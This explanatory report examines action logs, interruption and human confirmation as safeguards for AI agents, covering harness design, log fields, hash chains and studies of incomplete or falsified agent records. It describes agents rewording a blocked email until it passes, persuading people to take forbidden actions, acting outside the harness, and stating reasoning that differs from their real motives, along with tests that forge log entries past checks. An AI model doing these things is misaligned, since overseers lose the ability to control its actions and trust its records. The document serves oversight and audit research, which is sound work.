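# Action logs, interruption and human confirmation as safeguards for deployed AI agents

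## What are the three safeguards, and how does an agent run with them?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can carry out actions as well as produce text. It can edit files, run commands, search a database, send email or pay an invoice, and it chooses which of these to do next. Most guidance for organisations that deploy agents recommends three safeguards. An *action log* is a stored record of each action the agent took, with its details, result, time and any approval. *Interruption* means that a person pauses, redirects or ends the agent's run while it is under way. *Confirmation* means that the agent waits for a person to approve or reject a proposed action. Organisations usually reserve confirmation for *critical actions*, those whose harm would be large or hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a disclosure.

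All three safeguards are also used outside AI. Banks keep ledgers, factory machines have stop buttons, and many companies require a second signature on large payments. With an AI agent, the same software often carries out the actions, writes the log, receives the order to stop and asks for confirmation, so it helps to know how that software works before judging the safeguards.

### Models, harnesses and tool calls

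*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script as an ordinary program would. For example, an agent asked to submit the receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and files it in the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may notice that it does not know the cap and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. Agents are useful because they can come up with steps like this that nobody programmed, but they need safeguards because the employer cannot list in advance everything they will do.

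The *harness* is the software that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. This use of the word is new. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, dates the term "harness engineering" to February 2026 and describes an agent as a model plus a harness, a formula that became popular around the same time.

Writers disagree about what counts as part of the harness. *Harness Engineering* includes everything except the model. Anthropic lists the tools and the environment (the product the agent runs in, and the files and websites it can reach) separately, and uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a loop, a tool interface, management of the text the model sees, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. This definition is stricter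 than everyday usage because it excludes software that lets a model act without any controls.

The model only writes a request, and the harness either carries it out or rejects it. These accounts agree on this, and it matters more for the safeguards than their differences do. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model does all the reasoning, while the harness dispatches the calls and records every step. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, also places approvals and interruptions in the harness.

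A *tool call* is one such request by the model, with its arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The call specifies a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents), the folder in which to run it, and an identifier. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation under the same identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then makes another call or writes a closing message to the user. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of calls.

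Bolin's account also explains why an agent needs a log in addition to its conversation history. The closing message might be "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but the real output is the changes to the user's disk, and a user who reads only the message has only the model's description of them. The history is also a poor archive, because once it grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier exchange, so that the model has room to continue. Engineers call this compaction, and Liu lists it as a risk to auditing when the method is opaque or specific to one vendor. An action log therefore has to be a separate record that compaction does not alter.

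### One step of the loop

A small invented case, adapted from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), shows where each safeguard applies. Zhao and colleagues constructed the case's records for teaching and did not run an agent.

A firm deploys a document agent that may read one matter folder (the documents belonging to a single case), summarise it, and email documents outside the firm. Its work involves one outside lawyer, but its email tool accepts any address. The firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval takes the form of a *grant*, a permission that a separate authorization server issues and records for a specific action. In this firm, a grant lists the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. One grant may cover several documents for one recipient, so a person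 can approve them as a batch. Every external email also passes through a mail gateway, which keeps its own delivery log.

Now suppose that an employee, Alvarez, asks the agent to send a summary to the outside lawyer.

1. The model proposes a call. Having read the folder, it writes a request to use `send_email`, with a recipient and an attachment. Nothing has left the firm, because at this point the call is only text.
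2. The harness checks the call. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a permission model with three outcomes: the harness allows an action automatically, requires approval for it, or prohibits it. Reading a file in the matter folder would go straight through. An external email with an attachment needs approval, so the agent waits.
3. Alvarez looks at the recipient and the document, and approves. In the constructed records for one such email, the authorization server logs the approval at 10:02:11. Had Alvarez refused, the harness would have told the model so, and the model might have proposed something else.
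4. The harness runs the call. The agent's own log entry bears the time 10:02:14, and the gateway records delivery at 10:02:15.
5. The result returns to the model, which plans its next step or tells Alvarez that the summary has gone.

Confirmation comes between the check and the execution. It is the only one of the three safeguards that can stop this email from being sent even if nobody is watching the run. Interruption can happen at any point. Alvarez can stop the agent while it is still reading the folder, between two calls, or after it has sent one of three emails, but stopping it at 10:02:16 does not undo the email sent at 10:02:15. The log records every step, and Alvarez may read it a minute later, or an auditor may read it the following year.

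Products vary this arrangement. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. The company also reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding product therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before the agent acts, rather than confirming each call, and can still step in while the agent carries it out. Anthropic says users tend to prefer exercising judgment at the level of the plan, but this is a developer's observation about its own customers and is weak evidence of whether they catch more mistakes that way.

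The permission check is also different from the *sandbox*, an enforced boundary around what the agent's software can reach at all. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* treats permissions as a layer inside that boundary that governs what the agent may do without asking, and notes that the two fail independently. Either can also have gaps. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. A deployer told that an agent "runs in a sandbox" or "asks before acting" should check which tools that applies to.

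### The 2023 proposal

The recommendation goes back to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper opens with the example of a baking assistant. A user who does not live in Japan tells it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate the shopping, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted an agreed baseline of good practice, so that after an accident it would be clear who had fallen short of it.

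The paper proposed seven practices: evaluate whether the agent suits the task, restrict its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious default behaviour, make its activity legible to the user, monitor it automatically, make its actions attributable to someone, and keep it interruptible. The practice on approval covers human confirmation, and the one on legibility covers the action log. The paper presented the practices as a starting point and listed open questions for each.

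By 2026, international guidance on agents commonly listed the same three ideas as separate principles, called auditability, interruptibility and human oversight, and some laws had begun to require them. Liu's 2026 recommendations include explicit approval gates, state-changing actions that a person can interrupt and reverse, and documentation of how the harness stores the record of a run.

The 2023 paper's case for confirmation starts from reliability. Shavit and colleagues thought some decisions were "too important for users to delegate" if there was even a small chance that an agent would get them wrong, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction. Testing does not remove that chance, because agents perform long sequences of actions and rare failures compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred-step task without a mistake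 only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). Shavit and colleagues reasoned that deployers may have to rely on human approval for the highest-stakes actions as long as they cannot measure and bound an agent's behaviour well.

The authors called for a log, a "ledger of actions taken by the agent", and described it as a lighter-touch method than approval that lets users see far more actions without slowing the agent much. They also wanted users to see the agent's written reasoning, but warned against trusting it fully, because early research had found models that did not rely on the reasoning they stated. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something is no substitute, because it is likely to make up a justification.

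"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" called interruption crude but "a critical backstop". A user should be able to trigger an orderly shutdown at any time, either of the whole agent or of one category of action, for instance by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials. The shutdown should extend to any other agents it has started. Because a user may be unwilling or unable to act, the paper suggested that the deployer and the data centre operator should also be able to stop the agent. It also described a hybrid of interruption and confirmation, in which the agent times out periodically and stays idle until a person reviews and reauthorises it.

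### Why the three go together

Shavit and colleagues offered their practices as "defense-in-depth", in which several imperfect layers each catch some of what the others miss. The document agent shows how this applies to the three safeguards.

Confirmation covers only the actions that someone thought to put on the list. The firm's rule applies to emails with attachments, so if the agent instead pastes a confidential paragraph into the body of an email, nobody gets a prompt. A log of every email would still show what happened, and a person who was watching could end the run before the agent did it again. Extending the rule to every email would close the gap but create many more prompts. The 2023 paper warned that people who must quickly approve many decisions give each one less thought, until approval becomes a "rubber stamp". Later experiments on human reviewers have given this concern considerable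 support.

A log prevents nothing, but it is useful where somebody can still repair the damage. The paper's practical rule is that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Somebody can fix a misfiled summary after reading the log, but sending a confidential document should require confirmation, because a later review would come too late if it went to the wrong recipient. Interruption depends on somebody noticing trouble in time, usually from the log or an odd request for approval, and in the constructed records only four seconds separate approval from delivery. An interruption can also leave a job half done, as in the paper's example of an agent stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations. Whoever takes over can then check the log to see which two people have been invited.

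The authors wrote that the practices together were insufficient even for the risks of 2023's agents, and that none of them dealt with attackers who hijack an agent. They also described how an agent could get around a hard restriction by emailing a person and persuading them to take the action it may not take itself.

Safeguards protect best when they fail separately, but a harness that requests the approvals, handles the stop command and writes the log is a single point of failure for all three. A bug in the harness, or an agent that finds a way to act outside it, could bypass confirmation and leave no record that it was bypassed. The firm in the example is partly protected because the authorization server holds the grants and the mail gateway logs the deliveries, and neither is part of the harness.

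## What must an action log record to be useful?

According to Zhao and colleagues, operators commonly claim of their agents that "every external action is logged." This claim can mean several things.

For the document agent in Alvarez's firm, an action log could be a record of everything the model writes. That record would include the request to send an email, but not whether the harness carried it out. A log of executed tool calls would show this, but if it holds only tool names and times, it shows that the agent sent an email at 10:02:14 and not who received it. Recording each call's arguments and result adds the recipient, the attachment and whether the mail system accepted the message. The broadest kind of log also includes retries, attempts that a permission check blocked, approvals and refusals, and handoffs between agents.

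An action log should also record the events surrounding each action, as an example in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. An agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version. Without these events, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent did its job or reworded a prohibited email until it got through. The paper also reports that current agent traces rarely represent retries, approvals or handoffs as identifiable phases.

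### A sample entry

This entry is adapted from the constructed records of Zhao and colleagues, with an invented recipient address. It covers the email that Alvarez approved.

```
{"corr": "tx-19",
 "subject": "user:alvarez",
 "agent": "doc-agent/2.4.1",
 "tool": "send_email",
 "args": {"to": "counsel@example.org",
          "attachment_sha256": "9f2c...e1"},
 "t": "2026-03-04T10:02:14Z",
 "authz": {"grant": "g-5531",
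           "issuer": "as.example-firm.com"}}
```

- `corr` is a correlation identifier. If other systems store the same value, an auditor can match their records of this email to the agent's.
- `subject` is the person for whom the agent acted.
- `agent` gives the agent's name and version, which matters because an update may change its behaviour.
- `tool` and `args` describe the action. The arguments include the recipient and the attachment's hash, so an auditor can check which file the agent sent without the log storing the file.
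- `t` is the time of the action.
- `authz` contains the grant that the agent relied on and the server that issued it. The auditor still has to confirm with the server's own record that the grant exists and covers this email.

The entry has no field for the result, so the firm in the example has to check the mail gateway to find out whether the email went through. It also has no field for the permission check's decision, or for whether this was a first attempt or a retry. A deployer whose rules depend on those facts would need to add fields for them.

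Logs that developers build for debugging tend to be weaker on `subject` and `authz` than on the calls themselves. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) read 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or action traces, but only 17 clearly described the limits of an agent's authority. One person coded the documents, without a completed check by a second coder, and the sample covers what developers and researchers published, which may differ from what deployed systems do. The imbalance is still plausible, because a developer needs to know what the agent called to fix a bug, and people ask who allowed the call only later.

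### Five questions for an auditor

Nian and colleagues derive one dimension of auditability from each thing an auditor would have to determine after an incident: what action took place, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the document agent's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
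| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows an email but omits the recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context did it happen? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the harness blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone determine whether it complied? | Nothing in the log links the email to a grant |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows which sub-agent sent the email but not that Alvarez started the task |
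| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | The log is an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit without trace |

The paper defines measures for each dimension and uses two for action recoverability, coverage and fidelity. *Coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action. Suppose the document agent takes ten relevant actions and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one. A log that lists all ten with only the tool name and the time has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity. A log that lists six of them with every field has 60% coverage and 100% fidelity. A vendor could truthfully describe the first as a log of every action, although an auditor could not reconstruct any of the actions from it.

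Nian and colleagues measure lifecycle coverage by both the share of phases that the log captures and the amount of activity in the missing ones, since a log that misses one phase in ten may have lost a single step or a thousand. Neither measure shows whether a missing phase never took place or the system failed to record it. If a log has no approval entry, for example, a reader can't tell whether the agent skipped the approval or the software failed to log it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

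Responsibility often runs along a chain, for instance from a user to an agent, a third-party add-on, a tool and an outside service. The software that executed the call is usually easy to identify, but the earlier links are harder, particularly when one agent delegates to another and the second chooses the add-on while running.

Evidence integrity has four levels. At the first, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, an *append-only* log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a *hash chain* stores in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them. None of these levels guarantees that the software recorded every action or that its entries are true.

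The other four dimensions all depend on integrity, since an auditor can conclude little from a log that somebody may have rewritten. The framework works well as a checklist, but it is untested. The paper includes no formal proof that five dimensions are enough, no guidance on what score is good enough, and no complete audit of a deployed agent using the framework.

### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

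Nian and colleagues apply policy checkability to *structural* policies, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a log against such a policy can give three results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or compliance is undecidable from the log. Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the result must be undecidable.

An auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if the log preserved every field needed for that decision. These fields may be spread across the records of several steps, including approvals as well as the action itself. If F is the set of needed fields and R₁, …, Rₙ are the sets of fields that the log preserved for the n relevant steps, then deciding the rule requires that F ⊆ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ.

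The paper says that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling the field "required". But the practical consequence is easy to overlook. If a log's format has no field for approvals, adding more entries in that format will not help anyone check whether an approval rule was followed.

Zhao and colleagues' records include an email, `tx-31`, that falls under the firm's approval rule for external emails with attachments (P-7). To check whether the email complied, an auditor needs its recipient, attachment hash and sending time. The auditor also needs the approval grant, including what it covers, who approved it and when.

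The agent's log entry for `tx-31` contains no grant reference, so the auditor cannot look up the grant. It also lacks a correlation identifier for matching the email to another system's record. The remaining option is to search the authorization server's log for a grant that covers this recipient and this attachment, but the firm lost that log for the hour in question during a storage migration. No surviving record contains the grant, so the verdict on `tx-31` is undecidable.

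Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because Alvarez may well have approved the email. The auditor knows only that no record of an approval survives. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the lost log as a record-keeping failure and logging the correlation identifier on every email in future.

Another email in the same set, `tx-23`, also has no grant reference in the agent's log, only a confirmation from the agent's chat interface. The authorization server's log is complete for that email and contains no matching grant, so the auditor can conclude that the email broke the rule. A gap in the agent's log therefore prevents a conclusion only when no other record can fill it, which is a reason to store references to other systems' records.

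A proposed standard has the same problem. The AI Identity Management System, a September 2026 draft from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, lists seven minimum audit fields. Zhao and colleagues point out that these include the action requested but omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A firm that recorded only these fields could not check P-7 for any email unless another system, such as its mail gateway, had stored the recipient.

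Investigators can recover some missing information afterwards, but not enough to make a rule like P-7 work. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an investigator with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In controlled tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the words and word fragments correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22–24%, against 0–4% for the comparison methods. Even a perfect version would show which agent wrote an email but not whether anybody had approved it.

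Rules that depend on meaning are even harder to check. For example, no fixed list of log fields is enough to determine whether an agent obeyed an instruction to avoid "information that could identify the customer". The framework does not cover such rules.

### What logging costs in time

Nian and colleagues argue that detailed logging slows an agent only slightly, citing a test of Aegis, an open-source tool that intercepts agents' tool calls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how the tool works. Aegis holds each call the model requests, extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for 22 patterns associated with attacks or data leaks, and checks the call against the deployer's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. For each decision, it adds a signed entry to a hash chain.

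Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. (A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values, including a median of 8.1.) A model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a one-second response.

The test was small. Yuan and colleagues ran it on a local deployment, so delays may be longer for a company that sends its calls to a distant server. They made the calls one after another, so the results do not show what happens when many agents use the tool at once. Yuan and Zhao, two of the three authors, also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three blocks of their evidence come from their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen the case.

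The same test included 500 harmless calls, of which Aegis wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. This is the error rate of the scan that decides whether to block a call, not of the log entries. With so few errors, the true rate for similar calls could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 2.6%. All six false alarms were database queries whose conditions contained an "or", which resembles a common attack on databases. An agent that often queries databases would probably trigger more false alarms than one that mostly reads files.

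Measurements from other systems suggest that writing the log entry is a tiny part of the delay. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating-system component that checks calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. It reports 0.73 microseconds for each hash-chained audit entry, less than a ten-thousandth of Aegis's median delay. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, reports that all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on average over 5,000 runs on one laptop. It did not measure performance under heavy load and claims only that the overhead per request is small. These are all developers' figures for their own systems, and they measure different things, but they would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred or more before speed became a good reason not to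 keep a log.

### Actions and stated reasoning

Many developers also want to keep the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning in which it may set out a plan or explain why it chose a tool. Developers can check the log entry for `tx-19` against other systems' records, because the mail gateway stored the recipient and the authorization server stored the grant. But if the model writes that it sent the file because the lawyer needed it before a hearing, no other system has a record that can confirm this was the reason.

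The reasoning is still useful to an investigator. If an agent sends a file to the wrong address, the action log records the address, while the reasoning may show that the agent copied it from an instruction hidden in a document. Plans the agent considered and rejected may leave no other trace. Google's guidance on secure agents recommends logging intermediate reasoning steps where feasible, as well as inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs.

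It is hard to know how far to believe the reasoning an agent states in a log. Shavit and colleagues warned about this problem, research at Anthropic supports their warning, and international guidance on agents in 2026 treats the problem as a limitation. The 2026 work on agent logs has not solved it. Yuan and colleagues leave comparing an agent's chain of thought with its actual tool call to future work, so a signed Aegis entry is evidence of what the agent requested but not of why. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation, validation and statement of confidence used to justify the action. Only four of the 63 documents they studied clearly described a checker independent of the component doing the work.

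This evidence does not show how often agents' stated reasons differ from their real ones, so an investigator should treat the reasoning as a source of leads. A written plan to get around a rule deserves immediate attention. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence, because the model may have left out whatever mattered. The investigator should use the recipient, the hash and the grant to decide whether the agent broke a rule such as P-7.

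### Storage, retention and privacy

Researchers have published little about how much storage agent logs need, but a rough calculation suggests that the results of calls can take up far more space than the log entries themselves. With a signature and a chain hash added, the sample entry would take up about half a kilobyte. An agent that carries out a thousand tasks a day, with twenty calls per task, would produce about 10 megabytes of entries a day, or less than 4 gigabytes a year. If the firm also stored the full result of every call, and the average result were a 50-kilobyte document, the total would rise to about a gigabyte a day. Storing a hash in place of each document would bring the total back down, but a hash is useful only while somebody else still has the document to compare it with.

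Privacy and security are probably bigger worries than cost. An agent's log can contain the text of customers' files, passwords or access keys that someone passed to a tool, and a detailed account of what each employee asked for and when. Screenshots from an agent that uses a web browser may capture whatever else was on the page. Shi and DiFranzo warn that rich logs can expose this material to developers and auditors who do not need it. Citing earlier research by Chappidi and colleagues, they add that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, increase surveillance and provoke resistance. The log also becomes a target for attackers because it gathers data that the firm may otherwise keep in separate systems.

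Shi and DiFranzo propose to limit what a log may be used for, who can see it and how long the firm keeps it. Everyone would see a different part of the same record. A user would see the consequential steps and what can still be changed, while a developer would see the detailed run with its errors. An auditor would also see the policy versions, the approvals and any overrides. Somebody who never used the agent but was affected by it, such as a customer whose booking it cancelled, would see only that action, its claimed basis and how to get it corrected. Each action would have the same identifier in every view, so that people in a dispute can confirm they are discussing the same event.

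Choosing how long to keep logs involves a similar compromise. If a firm deletes its logs after a week, a customer who discovers a mistake after a month has no evidence, but keeping everything indefinitely creates a permanent record of the firm's staff. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting different retention periods for different classes of action and keeping the relevant entries longer once a dispute begins. The law may also set a minimum period.

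Reduced views leave the full record intact, so they protect privacy without making the log less complete. They do not help if the full record leaks, or if data-protection law prohibits collecting so much. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive logs can conflict with data minimisation requirements in laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They mention selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as possible remedies, but say their work does not establish which of these would keep a log good enough for an audit.

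Under Proposition 1, removing any field from the log may leave some rule undecidable. If a firm replaces each recipient's address with a hash, for example, an auditor can still hash the address in the grant and check whether the two match. However, the auditor can no longer see whether the address was outside the firm, which determines whether P-7 applies. The firm could solve this by adding a field that marks each recipient as internal or external.

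Hash chains also complicate deletion, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. A firm can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of it in the chain. It can then delete the data and still verify the chain, but it can no longer check compliance with rules that depend on the deleted data.

These remedies work best when the firm knows in advance which rules it will want to check. Zhao and colleagues advise that the independent record of an agent's actions should contain only the fields that the decision rule needs. That is sensible for checking P-7, but an investigation may start from a problem that no rule covers. If the agent pastes a confidential paragraph into the body of an email, the firm would have no reason to keep that body in a log designed around P-7, and it might never find out what the agent disclosed. Keeping every email body would preserve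 that evidence, but the firm would also be storing thousands of private messages that nobody will ever need to investigate. It could keep full bodies for a short period behind strict access controls and the smaller record for longer, but it would still have to guess how quickly somebody will notice a problem.

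## Can a log be trusted to be complete, and does anyone read it?

A log with a field for everything an auditor needs can still mislead. It lacks *integrity* if somebody has changed or deleted an entry since the harness wrote it, and it is not *complete* if the harness never wrote an entry for a relevant action. The term "tamper-evident" refers only to integrity.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes visible. It relies on hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that a grant uses to identify an attachment. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. For the document agent's log, the chain works like this:

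1. The harness writes the entry for the first email and computes the entry's hash.
2. It writes the entry for the second email, includes the first entry's hash in it, and computes the hash of the whole.
3. It continues in the same way, so that each entry contains the hash of the one before.
4. An auditor recomputes all the hashes from the beginning and compares each with the copy in the next entry.

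If someone later changes the recipient in the first entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the second entry. Correcting that copy changes the second entry's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the third. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later entry.

An administrator who controls the whole log can do that in a moment with a computer. They can also delete the last few entries, since no remaining entry contains their hashes. Digital signatures stop outsiders from doing this, but not the person who holds the signing key. The usual remedy is a *checkpoint*, in which the firm regularly gives the latest hash to another party. If somebody then rewrites the earlier entries, the chain will no longer produce the hash that the other party holds.

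*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way. The prototype adds a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In tests on synthetic runs, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm, as expected, because any such change alters a hash. It publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events with one checkpoint every 100 events. The paper describes this as worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. For an internal audit, it describes a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite as enough.

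Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete log, because their recorder protects only the events that reach it. The recorder also cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which an auditor receives a signed, hash-chained log from a document agent, and the log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

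The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness does not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no grant for this email, but that does not prove the agent broke the firm's rule, because the auditor cannot tell who sent it. A gateway record of which program sent each email would have settled this. The auditor also cannot rule out that somebody rewrote the whole chain, because nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint.

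Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They treat the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, which writes its own records. They assume that this party may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it never confirms a false claim and never rejects a true one.

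Two different histories of the same month can produce the same agent log. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. In the other, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both histories, but the claim "every email had a grant" is true only in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

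The same reasoning applies to any log that shows no violations, because a violation could always have gone unlogged. Signatures and checkpoints of the agent's log do not help, because leaving out email *c* changes none of the entries they protect.

This result follows quite directly from the assumption that the audited party may omit actions. Soundness is also a strict standard. An auditor who would accept a high probability could read the harness's code, or run some known actions through it and check whether they appear in the log. The proof excludes such evidence because it covers only what an auditor can conclude from records. It also does not show that one independent record is enough. The mail gateway's record would include email *c*, but not a document that the agent uploaded through a web form.

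### How often harnesses leave things out

Whether omissions matter in practice depends on how often real harnesses make them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions in deployed software and tested who would notice them.

The study began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three keep an append-only log that the harness writes. A language model did this audit, quoting a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework in which anything outside the harness writes the record. Human annotators checked some of the audit's verdicts on other properties, but none of its verdicts about the record. The sample excludes products without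 public source code, such as Claude Code.

The experiments used five of these harnesses, all for coding agents: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Of the fourteen tasks, eight recreated failures from production incidents and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each used in 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 was used in 84 runs on three of the harnesses. In every run, software outside the harness kept a separate record.

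To test what a hash chain proves, the researchers added one to aider's record and then made aider falsify the record. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model never wrote. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, because it protects false entries just as it does true ones.

SWE-agent's logs omitted tool calls even without any interference. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an argument it did not accept. The logs of 19 of its 28 GPT-5.5 runs lacked at least one tool call the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing in total.

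At least 35 of those 37 were requests that SWE-agent had refused, so most of what the record left out was attempts rather than completed actions. This may hardly matter to someone debugging a program, but it would matter to an auditor who needs to know whether an agent tried something prohibited before it found an acceptable version.

In an automatic count of 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 (9%) that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The number also depended on the model. SWE-agent produced 4 misleading records in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12 misleading records with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5, which tends to add an argument that SWE-agent rejects. A firm that switches models should therefore test its log again.

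### Whether readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would spot an omission or a false entry. They altered each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or adding one item. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged altered and original records, without seeing the two versions of any record together.

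| Reader | Altered records called altered | Original records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records as suspect. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most useful reader, though it missed half of the alterations. These figures apply to careful changes, and readers would presumably catch a larger share of clumsy ones.

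Omissions were especially hard to detect. In a separate test with the aider records, the researchers asked two models whether each record was a faithful account, and neither could really tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of 14 unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Claude flagged the invented claim about the tests every time, but DeepSeek called 11 of those 14 records unfaithful, the same as for the honest ones. A reader can notice that a claim has no test output to support it, but a missing reply may leave no sign in the record.

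The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. Each had to quote the passages that supported its answers and mark whether anything beyond the agent's own words backed up each quotation. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 87% of its quotations as backed up, but a mechanical check found that 69% were. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should not rely on the model's own assessment of how well supported its conclusions are.

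### Adding a second writer

A *second writer* is a component outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. In the Hearsay study, it recorded events at two points that a harness cannot avoid: the connection to the model, where it stored every request and reply, and the operating system, where it logged every process that started and every file that changed.

A program then compared this outside record with the harness's own. If an item appeared only in the outside record, the harness had left it out, and if it appeared only in the harness's record, somebody had invented or changed it.

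The strongest test used the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and the researchers set all the comparison rules before any of those records existed. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as containing invented or changed items. It reported omissions in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had in fact dropped the tool calls.

An earlier test on DeepSeek runs shows that the number of false alarms depends heavily on the program's rules. The program reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these 37 contained a final tool result that the harness had stored but never sent back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for this and a few other harmless differences, one false alarm remained. A firm that installs a second writer should likewise expect to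 spend time working out which differences are normal.

Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own system. They gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line fix after the first round stopped all 50 attempts in the second round.

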